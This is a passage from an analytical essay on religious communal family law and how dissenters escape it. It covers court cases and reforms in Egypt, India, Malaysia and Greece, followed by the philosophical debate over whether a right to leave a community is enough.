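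Wives also used the rule. Hala Sidqi, a well-known Coptic actress, tried for most of the 1990s to get a divorce. In 2000, a new law let Muslim wives end a marriage without proving fault if they gave up their financial claims on the husband. On her lawyer's advice, Sidqi moved to the Syrian Orthodox Church while her husband remained a Copt. The judge could then apply Islamic law and granted the divorce. Her new church let her remarry, which the Coptic Church would not have done. This resembled the exchange of courts in Ottoman Damascus, except that Sidqi had to change her church to get a different law from the same judge.

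Converting to Islam could also have freed her, but with the same consequences for her children and inheritance as under the Ottomans. Moving from one church to another had much less serious consequences for her.

### Leaving Islam, and the Baha'is

A Muslim wife who becomes a Christian in Egypt has no such options. No statute makes apostasy a crime, but officials do not change a Muslim's religion on the register. Mohammed Hegazy, a convert to Christianity, sued for the change in 2007 and lost in 2008. The wife would legally remain a Muslim, so she could not marry a Christian man and her children would be Muslims. If a court accepted that she had left Islam, she would lose her marriage and her inheritance, as in Lebanon.

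Converts who were born Christian have had more success. In 2008 the Supreme Administrative Court ruled that Christians who had become Muslims could be listed as Christians again on their identity cards, with a note that they had once been Muslims. The outcome depended on a person's religion at birth, as it had in the diplomatic bargaining of 1844.

Even a Muslim who does not want to leave Islam can have his marriage annulled over religion. Islamist lawyers sued Nasr Hamid Abu Zayd, a Cairo professor, over his writings on the Koran. In 1995 an appeal court declared him an apostate and annulled his marriage, although he insisted that he was a Muslim and his wife wanted to stay with him. The couple moved to the Netherlands. A 1996 law transferred the power to bring such suits from private citizens to public prosecutors, which made similar cases less likely but left the rule about apostates'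 marriages in place.

The Baha'is, whose religion began in nineteenth-century Iran, have no place in Egypt's system. Nasser dissolved their institutions in 1960. When Egypt introduced computerised identity cards, the form accepted only Islam, Christianity and Judaism, so a Baha'i who refused to lie could not get a card and had trouble studying, working or opening a bank account. In 2009 the Supreme Administrative Court allowed Baha'is to get cards with a dash in the space for religion, but Egypt still has no marriage law that covers them. Israel, where the Baha'is have their world centre, has recognised them as a community since 1971.

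### Egypt's family bill for Christians

In April 2026 Egypt's cabinet approved the country's first unified family bill for Christians, as Ahram Online's *Egypt cabinet approves draft family law for Christian Egyptians* (2026) reported. The bill covers six denominations, whose churches helped write it over 35 committee sessions. The public first saw the text twelve days after the cabinet approved it.

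Al Manassa's *The unholy ghost of civil marriage* (2026) describes the main articles. Article 21 would end the practice that Sidqi used, because a spouse who changed denomination during the marriage would remain under the law of the church that married them. Adultery would still be a ground for divorce, but the injured spouse would have to sue within six months of learning about it. A new "civil dissolution" would be available after three years of continuous separation if life together had become impossible, and Copts could also seek one if a spouse had endangered their life. Catholics could obtain neither divorce nor dissolution.

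Even after a court ended a marriage, the churches would keep the power to give or refuse permission to remarry, and anyone divorced for adultery could not remarry at all. Freddy Elbaiady, an Evangelical member of parliament, called this a paradox: "The court can rule for divorce, but it cannot rule for marriage." An earlier draft had contained a chapter on civil marriage, which was removed after Pope Shenouda objected.

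Christians disagree about whether the bill is an improvement. *Critics slam new draft Christian Personal Status Law* (El-Dabea and Othman, 2026) reports on a Cairo round table where the human rights lawyer Hoda Nasrallah called it a major gain that judges would apply Christian rules and could no longer reject them in the name of Islamic law or public order. She also welcomed equal inheritance for sons and daughters. But she objected to the three-year wait and to a church certificate that everyone would need before marrying, because a priest could ask whether the person went to confession before issuing it. The writer Kamal Zakher worried about the thousands of couples already in court, since the bill would apply only to disputes that began after it became law.

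The Egyptian Initiative for Personal Rights, a human rights group, is more critical. Its researcher Ishak Ibrahim argues that the bill gives church leaders something close to guardianship over Copts and treats them as followers instead of independent individuals, according to Nagwa Ibrahim (2026), in *Will the Christian Personal Status Law End Family Crises?*. This criticism is fair for the certificate and the remarriage permit, but less so for Article 21, which would also stop a husband from changing church to divorce his wife against her will. For a wife in Sidqi's position, the bill would replace a quick divorce under Islamic law with a three-year separation, and her church could still refuse to let her remarry.

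The government sent the bill to parliament in May, but the session ended without a debate on it, as Veto's *The Personal Status Bill Faces the Unknown in Parliament* (2026) reported. The bill had still not become law in mid-November, when Ishak Ibrahim presented his criticisms.

### How people work around the law

Sezgin compared Israel and Egypt with India, using archives, interviews and court visits, to find out whether some forms of communal family law do less harm than others, and found little difference. In all three countries the laws restricted people's freedom of religion, equality before the law, rights within marriage and chance of a fair hearing. The result is discouraging for Egypt, where secular judges replaced clerics seventy years ago, and suggests that the content of the law, and whether a person can refuse it, matter more than who applies it. But Sezgin's methods are better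 at showing what kinds of harm occur than how many people suffer them, so one system could still harm far more people than another.

Sezgin also describes people challenging official interpretations of communal law and looking for ways round them. Sidqi changed her legal community to come under a different law. Israeli women have tried to change the law from within, and since the 1990s Orthodox women have trained as advocates and represented wives before the all-male rabbinical courts. Working from within is slow, but it can help a woman get a divorce that her own community will accept, which a certificate from Utah cannot do.

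Most of the other workarounds favour people who have money or plan ahead. Couples who marry in Cyprus must be able to pay for the trip, and they must already distrust their community's law before the wedding, when they are least likely to be thinking about divorce. The legal workarounds also depend on the state's continued tolerance. A Lebanese minister stopped registering civil marriages without any change in the law, and Egypt's churches and government have agreed on an article that would stop spouses from getting a divorce by changing church.

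Marriage abroad may also help to keep the religious courts in place. Couples who can marry abroad have less reason to campaign for civil marriage at home, much as Ottoman merchants with access to consular courts had less reason to demand commercial reform. This effect is hard to prove, since many Lebanese and Israelis who married abroad have campaigned for civil marriage, but it would explain why politicians in both countries readily accept foreign civil marriages while refusing to introduce civil marriage themselves.

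## National courts and communal law in India, Malaysia and Greece, 1985 to 2026

Lebanese and Israeli couples who dislike their community's marriage law often avoid it by marrying abroad. In India, Malaysia and Greece, some people have instead asked a higher court to protect them from a communal rule. Several won, but this did not always help them much, because a parliament could change the law or the police could fail to act.

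### Shah Bano's maintenance

Independent India kept separate family laws for its religious communities. In 1955 and 1956 Parliament rewrote Hindu family law, banning polygamy and allowing divorce, and applied the new acts to Sikhs, Jains and Buddhists. It left Muslim law largely unchanged. Under Article 44 of the constitution, the state must work towards one civil code for all citizens, but courts cannot enforce this duty.

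The separate laws became a national dispute with the Supreme Court of India's decision in *Mohd. Ahmed Khan Vs. Shah Bano Begum and Ors* (1985). Shah Bano had married Khan, a lawyer, in 1932, and they had five children. He drove her out of their home in 1975, as the court noted when it returned to the case in 2001. He paid her 200 rupees a month for about two years and then stopped. In April 1978 she asked a magistrate in Indore for 500 rupees a month under section 125 of the criminal procedure code, which requires a man with sufficient means to support a wife who cannot support herself. That November he divorced her by pronouncing talaq, the Islamic formula by which a husband repudiates his wife.

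The magistrate awarded her 25 rupees a month, although she put her husband's income at about 60,000 a year. A higher court raised the sum to 179.20 rupees, and Khan appealed. He argued that Islamic law required him to support a divorced wife only during the iddat, a waiting period of about three months. He had also deposited 3,000 rupees as mahr, the sum a Muslim husband promises his bride. The code required a magistrate to cancel a maintenance order if the wife had already received everything her personal law made payable "on divorce".

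Five judges, none of them Muslim, dismissed the appeal. They held that section 125 was meant to prevent destitution and applied to wives of every religion. They also held that mahr, money a husband settles on his wife, did not count as a payment on divorce, because he settled it out of respect for her and respect was not a reason to divorce her.

This was enough to decide the case, a dispute over 179 rupees a month, and the court had already ruled for divorced Muslim wives in two earlier cases. But Chief Justice Chandrachud also addressed how Muslims should read the Koran, citing two verses to show that Islam itself required a husband to provide for a divorced wife. He then took up whether Muslims should keep their own law. He complained that Article 44 had become "a dead letter", and said that a common code would help national integration by removing "disparate loyalties".

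The All India Muslim Personal Law Board, an organisation of religious scholars and other Muslim leaders, had joined the case on Khan's side and now led large protests. In November 1985 Shah Bano publicly disowned the judgment. She was in her seventies and under heavy pressure, so it is hard to know what she wanted. The governing Congress party, alarmed by losses in by-elections, passed the Muslim Women (Protection of Rights on Divorce) Act in May 1986.

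The act seemed to give Khan's side what it wanted. A husband had to make "a reasonable and fair provision" within the waiting period. After that, the wife's relatives had to support her or, if no relative could, the board that managed Muslim endowments did. A divorced couple could still use section 125, but only if both agreed, and few husbands had any reason to agree.

Danial Latifi, one of Shah Bano's lawyers, challenged the act. In 2001 the Supreme Court upheld it by reading "within" as a deadline. The husband had about three months to pay, but the payment had to provide for his former wife's future beyond that period. The women's rights lawyer Flavia Agnes has argued that this left many wives better off, because they could claim a lump sum without the 500-rupee monthly limit in section 125. Her argument is persuasive where the husband has savings, but a labourer's former wife may get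 more from monthly payments than from a lump sum he cannot raise.

The argument continued for another two decades. A husband's lawyer again claimed that the act of 1986 overrode any other law on the subject, but in July 2024 the Supreme Court of India (2024) disagreed and let divorced Muslim women use section 125, the act, or both.

### Converting to marry again

Reformed Hindu law allowed a man only one wife, but some husbands thought they could marry again by converting to Islam. *Sarla Mudgal* (1995) involved several women whose husbands had tried this. Meena Mathur had been married for about ten years and had three children when she learned that her husband had married Sunita Narula after both converted to Islam. Narula, who was also before the court, complained that he had since returned to Hinduism and promised to support his first family, leaving her, still a Muslim, without support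 under either Hindu or Muslim law.

The Supreme Court held that a Hindu marriage continued until a court dissolved it under Hindu law, so the husband's second marriage was void and he was guilty of bigamy. Hindu men could no longer convert to take a second wife, as the colonial courts had let them do. The ruling also followed the principle that one spouse cannot impose a new personal law on the other, which those courts had applied when they refused to free converted wives from their marriages. The principle was less harsh in 1995 because a Hindu wife could by then get a divorce, including on the ground that her husband had converted. Narula gained very little because the ruling meant that her own marriage was void.

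Justice Kuldip Singh used the case to call for a common code, arguing that more than 80 percent of citizens already lived under codified personal law. But most Indians' acceptance of reform to their own law was not evidence that the remaining citizens had accepted reform to theirs. Muslim organisations objected, and in 2000 the court explained that it had not ordered the government to introduce a code.

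### Instant divorce

Shayara Bano's husband ended their marriage of thirteen years in October 2015 by sending her a document with the word talaq written three times. The divorce took effect at once and could not be revoked. She argued before the Supreme Court of India that this form of divorce was not part of Islamic law and violated her constitutional rights to equality and liberty. The Personal Law Board replied that it was not the courts' role to reform a religion, although it accepted that the practice was sinful.

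In August 2017 the court ruled for her by three votes to two, but the majority disagreed on why. Justices Nariman and Lalit held that an act of 1937, which made Islamic law binding on Muslims in family matters, had turned instant divorce into state law, and that Parliament could not enforce anything so arbitrary. Justice Joseph thought the practice contradicted the Koran and so had never been valid Islamic law. The two dissenters considered the practice a protected part of religion and wanted Parliament to deal with it.

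Nariman's reasoning protects a dissenter better because it applies whatever the religion teaches. Joseph's reasoning is easier for believers to accept, but it would not help a wife whose community's texts were clearly against her. It also requires a judge, in this case a Christian, to decide between rival readings of Islam.

Muslim women's groups had campaigned for the ruling, but they disagreed about the law that followed. In 2019 Parliament made pronouncing an instant divorce a crime punishable by up to three years in prison. Supporters said husbands were ignoring the judgment. Critics objected that a Muslim man could go to prison for words that no longer had any legal effect, while a Hindu who abandoned his wife would not. They also asked how a man in prison could support his family.

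### The Uttarakhand code and its successors

The Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), the Hindu nationalist party that has governed India since 2014, has long promised a common civil code. The BJP-governed state of Uttarakhand passed one in February 2024, and it took effect in January 2025. The code bans polygamy, gives sons and daughters equal inheritance, and allows only courts to grant divorces. Members of the Scheduled Tribes, communities that the constitution lists for special protection, are exempt and keep their own customs.

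Other states have followed:

- Gujarat's assembly passed a code on 24 March 2026, after opposition members walked out and asked for a select committee, as IANS's *Gujarat UCC gets President's assent, state moves towards implementation* (2026) reported. India's president approved it on 17 September. In October the state had yet to set a starting date, according to The Hitavada's *President’s nod to Guj UCC* (2026).
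- Assam's code received the president's approval on 29 September. The Sentinel's *Uniform Civil Code* (2026) reported a month later that the state had appointed a panel to write the detailed rules.
- Madhya Pradesh's assembly has passed a bill, and Rajasthan has introduced one, according to Sehgal (2026), in *The Central Government Is Set To Implement The Uniform Civil Code*.

Amit Shah, the home minister, wants all 21 states governed by the BJP and its allies to have uniform civil codes before the 2029 election. Law ministry officials told Nair (2026), in *Central UCC unlikely, 21 states to adopt Uttarakhand model*, that the government might drop its plan for a national draft and use Uttarakhand's code as the template. In November the law minister said the government was still committed to a code for the whole country, but Thakur (2026), in *UCC to be implemented across India, government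 committed, says Meghwal*, noted that Uttarakhand was still the only state to have fully implemented one.

The codes still allow religious weddings. In Gujarat, couples can marry by a Muslim nikah or a Hindu saptapadi, but they must register the marriage and meet the same conditions as everyone else (Kshatriya, 2026, *Gujarat UCC Bill gets President Murmu's assent*). In *Mohammad Shakib and Another Versus State Of Uttarakhand and Others* (2026), a couple asked the Uttarakhand High Court for protection from the wife's father, uncles and aunt, who opposed their marriage. The couple had married by Muslim rites in July and applied to register the marriage under the state's code.

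Unmarried couples who live together in Uttarakhand must also register, and can be jailed for up to three months if they do not. The registrar passes the record to the police, and tells the parents if either partner is under 21. The state defends registration as protection for women whose partners deny the relationship. But for couples from different communities, the danger often comes from their relatives. In *Sitara Versus State Of Uttarakhand* (2026), a divorced woman and her partner asked the Uttarakhand High Court in October for protection from her family and former husband. They had not yet registered, but the state's lawyer accepted that the state had a duty to keep them safe. On 1 December, Luthra (2026) reported in *Uttarakhand High Court Denies Protection To Couple* that the court had refused to protect two other adults who feared one partner's family, and had noted that they were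 not registered.

### Who writes a common code?

The best reason for a common code is that spouses stay under the same law when one of them changes religion. A wife who leaves her religion keeps the same law of marriage, custody and inheritance. She does not need to persuade a judge that her conversion is sincere, and her husband gains no legal advantage by converting. A Muslim daughter inherits the same share as her brother instead of half as much, and nobody has to ask a religious scholar what the law is.

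Opponents of a uniform civil code object that the majority will write it. Asaduddin Owaisi, a Muslim member of parliament, called the Uttarakhand code a Hindu code applied to everyone. The committee that drafted it had five members, none of them Muslim. The code generally forbids marriages between cousins, which Islam allows, unless the couple's custom permits them. The Hindu Marriage Act of 1955 has a similar rule.

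The objection is weaker against the code's main rules. Traditional Hindu law allowed men several wives, and daughters did not get equal rights in joint family property throughout India until 2005, so monogamy and equal inheritance were reforms for Hindus too. The newer codes also differ from the Hindu acts in places. Gujarat's code includes both parents among the first heirs, while the Hindu Succession Act includes only the mother.

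The exemption for tribes is harder to defend. If a tribal community's customs deserve respect even where they disadvantage daughters, a Muslim can reasonably ask why Islamic law does not deserve the same respect. Governments answer that the constitution specially protects tribal custom. That protection may prevent a state from including the tribes, but it does not show that equality matters less for tribal daughters.

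Separate codes in 21 states will not make one uniform law. Omar Abdullah, chief minister of Jammu and Kashmir, challenged the BJP to bring a bill to Parliament instead. Business Standard's *One Uniform Civil Code, many state versions* (2026) explains that the constitution lets both Parliament and the states legislate on family law. A central act normally prevails, but a state law can override it within the state if the president approves, until Parliament decides otherwise. Gujarat's code also covers its residents when they live elsewhere, so it follows the person, as personal law does. A Muslim from Gujarat living in Kerala could therefore come under a different marriage law from the Muslim next door.

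India has considered other approaches. In 1948 B.R. Ambedkar, who led the drafting of the constitution, told worried Muslim members that a future code might at first apply only to people who chose it. Since 1954 any couple has been able to marry under a civil law without giving up their religion, but they must give thirty days' public notice, which exposes them to hostile relatives. In 2018 the government's Law Commission concluded that a uniform code was "neither necessary nor desirable at this stage" and recommended removing discrimination from each personal law separately. That would keep the communities' laws, but Parliament would have to decide which parts were discriminatory.

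### Leaving Islam in Malaysia

Malaysia has both civil and sharia courts, and the outcome of a case often depends on which has jurisdiction. About two-thirds of Malaysians are Muslims. The individual states are responsible for Islamic family law, and their sharia courts have jurisdiction only over people "professing the religion of Islam". Until 1988 the civil High Courts sometimes overruled the sharia courts. Parliament then added Article 121(1A) to the constitution, which removed the High Courts' power over any matter within the sharia courts' jurisdiction. The amendment protected the communal courts from being overruled but did not provide for cases where the parties disagreed about whether someone was still a Muslim.

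Lina Joy was born to Malay Muslim parents in 1964 and named Azlina Jailani. She was baptised as a Catholic in 1998 and wanted to marry a Christian, which a Muslim woman could not legally do. The registration department changed her name but would not remove "Islam" from her identity card without a sharia court's certificate that she had left the religion. She argued that, as a Christian, she should not need an Islamic court's permission to practise her faith, and relied on the constitution's guarantee that every person may profess and practise a religion.

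The Federal Court, Malaysia's highest, ruled against Joy in May 2007 by two votes to one. The majority held that leaving Islam was a question of Islamic law, so the sharia court had to decide it. Richard Malanjum, the only non-Muslim on the bench, dissented. He pointed out that apostasy was an offence in some states, so the department was asking her to go to a court where she might have to incriminate herself. A crowd outside celebrated the verdict, and Joy, who had been living in hiding, reportedly left the country.

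The majority's rule makes the right of exit depend on the authority that the person wants to leave. Sharia courts sometimes let people leave Islam. In 2008 a court in Penang released a Chinese woman who had converted to marry and had never practised the religion. People born Muslim have found it much harder to leave. In 2007 officials in Malacca held Revathi Massosai, whose grandmother had raised her as a Hindu, in a religious rehabilitation centre for about six months. They gave her baby daughter to Revathi's Muslim mother, although the child's father was Hindu.

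In 2021 the Federal Court ruled for Rosliza Ibrahim, finding that she had never been a Muslim, because her parents had not been married and her mother was a Buddhist. The judges said the civil courts could decide whether someone had ever been a Muslim, but they left cases like Joy's to the sharia courts.

### Indira Gandhi's children

In 2009 M. Indira Gandhi, a Hindu kindergarten teacher in Ipoh, learned that her husband had become a Muslim and had converted their three children in their absence. He took the youngest, Prasana, who was eleven months old. A sharia court gave him custody of all three, and Indira could not contest the order there because she was not a Muslim. The civil High Court gave her custody in 2010, but he ignored its order.

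The police had conflicting orders from two courts that the state recognised. In 2014 the police chief said that officers were caught between them and suggested putting the child in a welfare home. In 2016 the Federal Court ordered the police to arrest the father.

In January 2018 the same court unanimously cancelled the children's conversions. It held that Article 121(1A) could not remove the civil courts' basic function of checking whether officials had acted lawfully. The official who registered the conversions had not followed the state's rule that a convert must recite the Islamic declaration of faith. The judges also held that the constitution's reference to the consent of a child's "parent" meant both parents, if both were alive.

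The ruling has helped other families. In 2024 the Court of Appeal cancelled the conversion of Loh Siew Hong's three children in the state of Perlis, and the Federal Court refused to hear the state's appeal. But the government had dropped a clause against one-parent conversions from a family law bill in 2017, so this protection rests on the judges' interpretation. The bill Parliament passed let either spouse seek a civil divorce after one converted to Islam. Previously only the spouse who had not converted could do so.

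Indira won on every important legal point, but in late 2025, more than sixteen years after her husband took her daughter Prasana, she was still leading protests to make the police find Prasana.

### A will in Western Thrace

When Greece and Turkey exchanged populations in 1923, the Muslims of Western Thrace, in north-eastern Greece, were allowed to stay. Greece promised in the Treaty of Lausanne that their customs would govern family matters. McGoldrick, in *Sharia Law in Europe?*, describes the religious law that survives there as a legacy of the Ottoman Empire. Turkey abandoned that law in 1926, when it adopted a civil code based on Switzerland's. In Western Thrace, muftis, Islamic scholars appointed by the Greek state, decided marriage, divorce and inheritance cases among more than 100,000 people.

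Chatitze Molla Sali of Komotini inherited her husband's whole estate in 2008 under a will he had made before a notary. His two sisters challenged it. They argued that the estate came under Islamic law and the mufti, not the Greek civil code, since their brother had been one of the region's Muslims (Cranmer 2018, *Sharia and inheritance in Western Thrace*). Two Greek courts ruled for the widow. In 2013 the country's highest civil court accepted the sisters' argument, and she lost three-quarters of the property.

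She won at the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against most European states, in *Molla Sali v. Greece* (2018). The judges ruled unanimously that Greece had discriminated against her because of her husband's religion, since she would have kept the estate if he had not been a Muslim. They accepted that a state could give a religious community its own law, but ruled that it could not stop a member from choosing the ordinary law, as her husband had done when he went to the notary. In 2020 the court gave Greece a year to restore her ownership, according to the summary *Sharia and its application*.

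Greece had changed the law while the case was pending. Parliament passed the reform by an overwhelming majority on 9 January 2018, according to KUREMER, a centre at Koç University in Istanbul. Since then, as Cranmer explains, a mufti has been able to hear a case only if everyone concerned agrees. Otherwise it goes to a civil court. A Muslim who wants Islamic law to govern their estate has to say so in a notarised declaration.

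### The party that wanted several legal systems

Fifteen years before *Molla Sali*, the same European court had condemned the idea of separate laws for religious communities. The case concerned Refah Partisi, the Welfare Party, which was the largest party in Turkey's parliament when the constitutional court dissolved it in 1998. Its leader, Necmettin Erbakan, had proposed in 1993 that each citizen should choose a legal system within a framework of general principles, and argued that Turkey had had such a system in the past. Other members had spoken of introducing sharia, and some of them had spoken of using force to do so.

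In *Refah Partisi* (2003), the court unanimously upheld the dissolution. It reasoned that a state with different laws for different religions could no longer guarantee everyone's rights or act as "the impartial organiser" of religious life. The court added that such a state would treat people differently according to their religion and make them obey rules they could not change.

The judgment is convincing about a system that assigns people to a religious law, but less so about Erbakan's stated proposal, which would have let people choose their law. The judges spent little time on that difference, and Judge Kovler, who agreed with the result, regretted that the court had not examined legal pluralism more closely. Still, the judges had reason to doubt that the choice would stay free, given what other party members had said and how close the party was to governing alone. *Molla Sali* suggests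 a narrower objection to plural law, which is that no one should have to live under a communal law against their will.

### A common code, a higher court or consent

| Remedy | What a dissenter has to do | Who decides a mixed dispute | How the protection can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common code | Nothing, if the code covers the person | One set of courts under one law | The legislature writes the code to suit the majority |
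| Review by a higher court | Sue, often for ten years | The higher court, in each case | Parliament changes the law, or officials do not carry out the judgment |
| Communal law by consent | Refuse to accept the communal judge | A civil court, unless both sides agree otherwise | Relatives or neighbours press the person to agree |

Review by a higher court depends on someone being willing to sue and endure the attention that follows. Shah Bano, for example, renounced the judgment she had won. Yet these cases changed the law for others, and Greece might not have reformed its law without a lawsuit. Courts can also protect people under the other two arrangements, though not reliably, as they have for couples in Uttarakhand threatened by relatives.

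Requiring consent seems to offer the most to both sides. Muslims in Thrace who trust the mufti can still use him, and a wife who does not can stop her husband from taking their dispute to him. But the same rule lets a husband block a wife who would prefer a religious judgment that her family will respect. Once both spouses have accepted the mufti's authority over a dispute, Greek law does not let either of them withdraw from that case. A father who chooses Islamic law for his estate also binds his daughters without their consent.

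Like the Greek arrangement, India's act of 1986 let a couple choose between two laws. If the husband refused, however, the case stayed under the act, whereas in Greece a refusal sends the case to the civil courts. Much therefore depends on which law applies when people disagree, and the Greek arrangement works only because dissenters can accept the civil law. The majority wrote that law too, and until 1982 the law recognised only religious marriages.

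## Whether a right to leave is enough: the philosophical debate since 1974

Since 2018 Greek law has let a Muslim in Western Thrace refuse the mufti's authority without leaving the community. Several political philosophers think a state need not offer this choice, and that a community may judge its members by its own law, even a harsh one, provided they are free to leave. Their critics answer that the people with the most reason to leave are often the least able to.

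### Nozick's framework for utopias

In *Anarchy, State and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick proposes a thought experiment in which anyone can create a world by imagining it and the people in it, and those people can imagine other worlds and leave for them. A world lasts only if everyone in it would rather stay. The closest real equivalent is a wide range of communities that people can found, join if the members accept them, and leave. Nozick calls this arrangement the framework and equates it with a minimal state, which protects people's rights and does little else.

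He argues that people differ too much for any one community to suit them all, and asks the reader to picture Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor and Moses in the same utopia. Even if a single best community existed, he thinks nobody could work out its details in advance, so people have to try communities and abandon the bad ones. The communities need not be liberal. One may ban books, and a small communist one may refuse to let members stay if they opt out of sharing.

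Nozick acknowledges that the real world falls short of the thought experiment. There may be too few like-minded people to form the community someone wants. Communities quarrel, moving is expensive, and some leaders will keep their members ignorant of the alternatives. The framework therefore needs a central authority to stop communities from invading one another, settle the conflicts they cannot settle peacefully, and enforce each person's right to leave. He does not say how to choose this authority or keep it within its limits, because he has "nothing special to add" to what others have written.

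Enforcing a right to leave requires more law than it first seems to. Nozick asks what should happen if the community paid for someone's education in return for a promise to work there, or if the person is abandoning a family or fleeing a punishment. He also asks what people may take when they leave. He doesn't answer these questions, saying only that the principles will be complicated. When only one spouse leaves, the central authority needs some law of marriage and custody, so even an authority that does little more than enforce the right to leave has to answer the questions that troubled judges in Calcutta and Cairo.

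Nozick also sees that "If you don't like it here, leave" is a weaker answer than "don't join", because somebody who has spent decades in a community may find that it has changed. He suggests that people write compensation for such changes into their contract when they join. That would protect an adult who chooses a community, but people born into one never signed anything, and nearly everyone who has lived under communal law was born into their community. Nozick thinks children must somehow learn what other lives are possible, but he admits that their community may object.

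The framework also has to survive opposition from people who want to force everyone into one pattern, whom Nozick calls imperialistic utopians. Econlib's *Subversive Innovation* points out that such people vote and argue in public like anyone else, so nobody can write the framework into law and expect it to last. In a 2001 book quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, Nozick still held the underlying idea that a society should enforce only respect for people's negative rights, meaning rights not to be interfered with.

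### Kymlicka and the millet

In *Two Models of Pluralism and Tolerance* (1992), Will Kymlicka used the Ottoman Empire to attack an assumption of the liberal philosopher John Rawls. Rawls thought that Europe's wars of religion had taught people to tolerate one another, and he took toleration to mean individual freedom of conscience. Kymlicka replied that the millets show a different kind of toleration. The empire protected religions from one another but let each suppress its own heretics, which made it "a federation of theocracies".

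Historians have since rejected the picture of three equal, self-governing millets that Kymlicka relied on. But his argument requires only that such a system be possible, and an Orthodox patriarch who could excommunicate members of his church under the sultan's protection is a sufficient example.

Kymlicka argues that religions can live in peace even if none of them tolerates dissent, so the need for peace alone cannot justify individual freedom. A liberal who wants to protect dissenters must give another reason. His is that people have an interest in autonomy, meaning the ability to examine the way of life they inherited and change it if they find it mistaken. Rawls had tried to rely on this idea in politics while leaving people free to reject it in private life. Kymlicka answers that politics and private life cannot be separated in this way, because a church that accepts the idea in politics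 can no longer ask for a law against conversion.

Moshe Halbertal's *Autonomy, Toleration, and Group Rights* offers the best reply. Halbertal takes the example of St Paul, who saw his conversion as something that happened to him and did not choose Christianity by weighing it against Judaism. Forcing him back would still have been wrong. On this view, coercion is wrong because it takes from people something that matters enormously to them, whether or not they reasoned their way to it.

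Under both arguments, it was wrong for the government of the Pueblo, a Native American people, to deny housing benefits to members who became Protestants. The arguments differ on the Amish, a Christian farming sect whose members may take their children out of school early. Kymlicka's argument implies that children should learn to compare ways of life. Halbertal would let a community teach loyalty to its own way of life, and even present the alternatives as false, as long as it does not punish members who leave.

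Halbertal explains better than Kymlicka why it is wrong to punish a convert. But his argument mainly protects people who have already changed their minds. It does little for a girl who has never heard of any other way of life, because she has no new commitment to protect. Of the two arguments, only Kymlicka's gives her a claim to hear about other ways of life.

Kymlicka separates the question of what liberal principles require from the question of who may impose them. He does not conclude that a state should force liberal rules on every community, and he often prefers negotiation. He accepts that a member's ability to leave counts against intervention, but denies that it is enough to justify what the community does. Segregation in the American South was not made legitimate by the fact that Black Americans could move north.

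The Ottoman model still has defenders. The Yaqeen Institute's *Tolerance, Minorities, and Ideological Perspectives*, updated in 2026, accepts that the model put the community before the individual and calls it arguably the more effective form of pluralism. It may well have been more effective at helping communities survive, but Kymlicka's objection concerns the individuals within them.

### Kukathas's case for leaving communities alone

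Chandran Kukathas accepts the consequence that Kymlicka resists. In *Are There Any Cultural Rights?* (1992), he argued that minority cultures have no special rights, because groups change over time and their leaders' interests often differ from their members'. But individuals are free to associate, and a community has authority over those who go along with its rules. The right a member must keep is the right to leave, which means something only if there is a wider society to go to.

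His book *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003) turned this into a general theory. Norton (2021), in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, explains the title: society is the sea and its associations are the islands. What makes the society liberal is that people can form islands and move between them, even if many of the islands are illiberal. (The blogger Scott Alexander gave a proposal of his own the name Archipelago in 2014.)

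Kukathas thinks people can be free to leave a group even if they would lose a great deal by leaving. An executive who would lose a large pension by resigning can still resign. He also thinks people can live by their conscience without having examined their lives. A devout woman who has never considered another religion may be living as she believes she should, and a state that insisted on her autonomy would be imposing its own ideal on her.

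The reasoning is clearest in Kukathas's lecture *Can a Liberal Society Tolerate Illiberal Elements?* (2001), which compares two imaginary societies founded on the same ban on aggression.

- In the Federation of Liberty, nobody may use force against a community that leaves outsiders alone. Communities may therefore mistreat their own members. Someone who escapes can find refuge outside, and nobody has to send them back, but outsiders may not break in to free those who remain unless the victims appoint them as agents.
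- In the Union of Liberty, nobody may lose a liberty without having consented. A central judicial body decides which communities meet this standard and who may intervene in those that do not.

Kukathas finds both the Federation and the Union unattractive. Slavery could in theory exist in the Federation. The Union needs a single authoritative interpretation of liberty and a judge with the final say, and the most powerful groups will probably gain control of that judge.

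The history of communal law gives considerable support to the fear that a dominant group will capture the state. Algeria's settlers kept Muslims from voting, and a committee with no Muslim members drafted Uttarakhand's common code. But powerful people capture communities too. A young wife had less influence over the elders who defined custom for colonial officials than a voter has over a parliament.

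The Federation also has trouble securing the right to leave, the one right Kukathas insists on. If a community locks its members in, they can't leave unless someone has the authority to inspect the community, decide who is being held, and free them by force. Protecting a captive's right to leave therefore requires some of the Union's enforcement powers. Kukathas could accept a central authority limited to this task, as Nozick does, but he would then have to say what counts as being held.

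Baccarini and Perhat (2021), in *Living According to Conscience*, share his wish to protect conscience but argue that his theory fails to do so. I think the clearest difficulty is the case of a believer who rejects one rule.

A Catholic who believes in the sacraments but wants a divorce cannot follow her conscience by leaving the Church, because she also believes she should stay. Jacob Levy, another theorist of group freedom, doubts that the conflict between groups and individual liberty can be resolved. Kukathas observes in Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2016) that, on Levy's account, we may have to live with some social disharmony.

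### Who is able to leave

Leslie Green's *Internal Minorities and Their Rights* (1994) drew attention to minorities within minorities, such as gay members of a conservative church. Green argued that a minority's dissenters have the same reasons for protection from their community as the community has for protection from the majority. Unlike a club, a religion or an ethnic group is something people grow up in, and it shapes who they are. Some people manage to tear themselves away, but that does not show that those who stay have no complaint. Green warned that without rights for internal minorities, a liberal society could become a "mosaic of tyrannies".

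Susan Moller Okin's *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002) applied the point to girls and women. In many communities girls get less schooling than boys, marry younger, have less say over whom they marry, and grow up being told that a good woman obeys. Each of these makes leaving harder and is also a reason a woman might want to leave. Okin concluded that those who most need a right of exit are the least able to use it.

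This weakens a woman's position even if she never tries to leave. Leaders have to listen to members who might plausibly leave. Some Ottoman communities, for example, let daughters inherit to keep them from going to the kadi. But leaders can ignore a wife who has no money and nowhere to live, because she is unlikely to leave.

Bhikhu Parekh, in *Varied Moral World*, argues that Okin's remedy would do more harm than the problem. He takes her to mean that minorities should reform themselves before they receive group rights, and calls this impractical and counterproductive. He points to Muslim girls in France and the Netherlands who chose to wear headscarves, partly to reassure their parents and partly to tell boys how they wished to be treated. The example is a good reason not to assume that women who follow a custom are its victims. It does not answer the argument about exit, since girls who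 attend a state school and can negotiate with their parents are not the ones Okin was most worried about.

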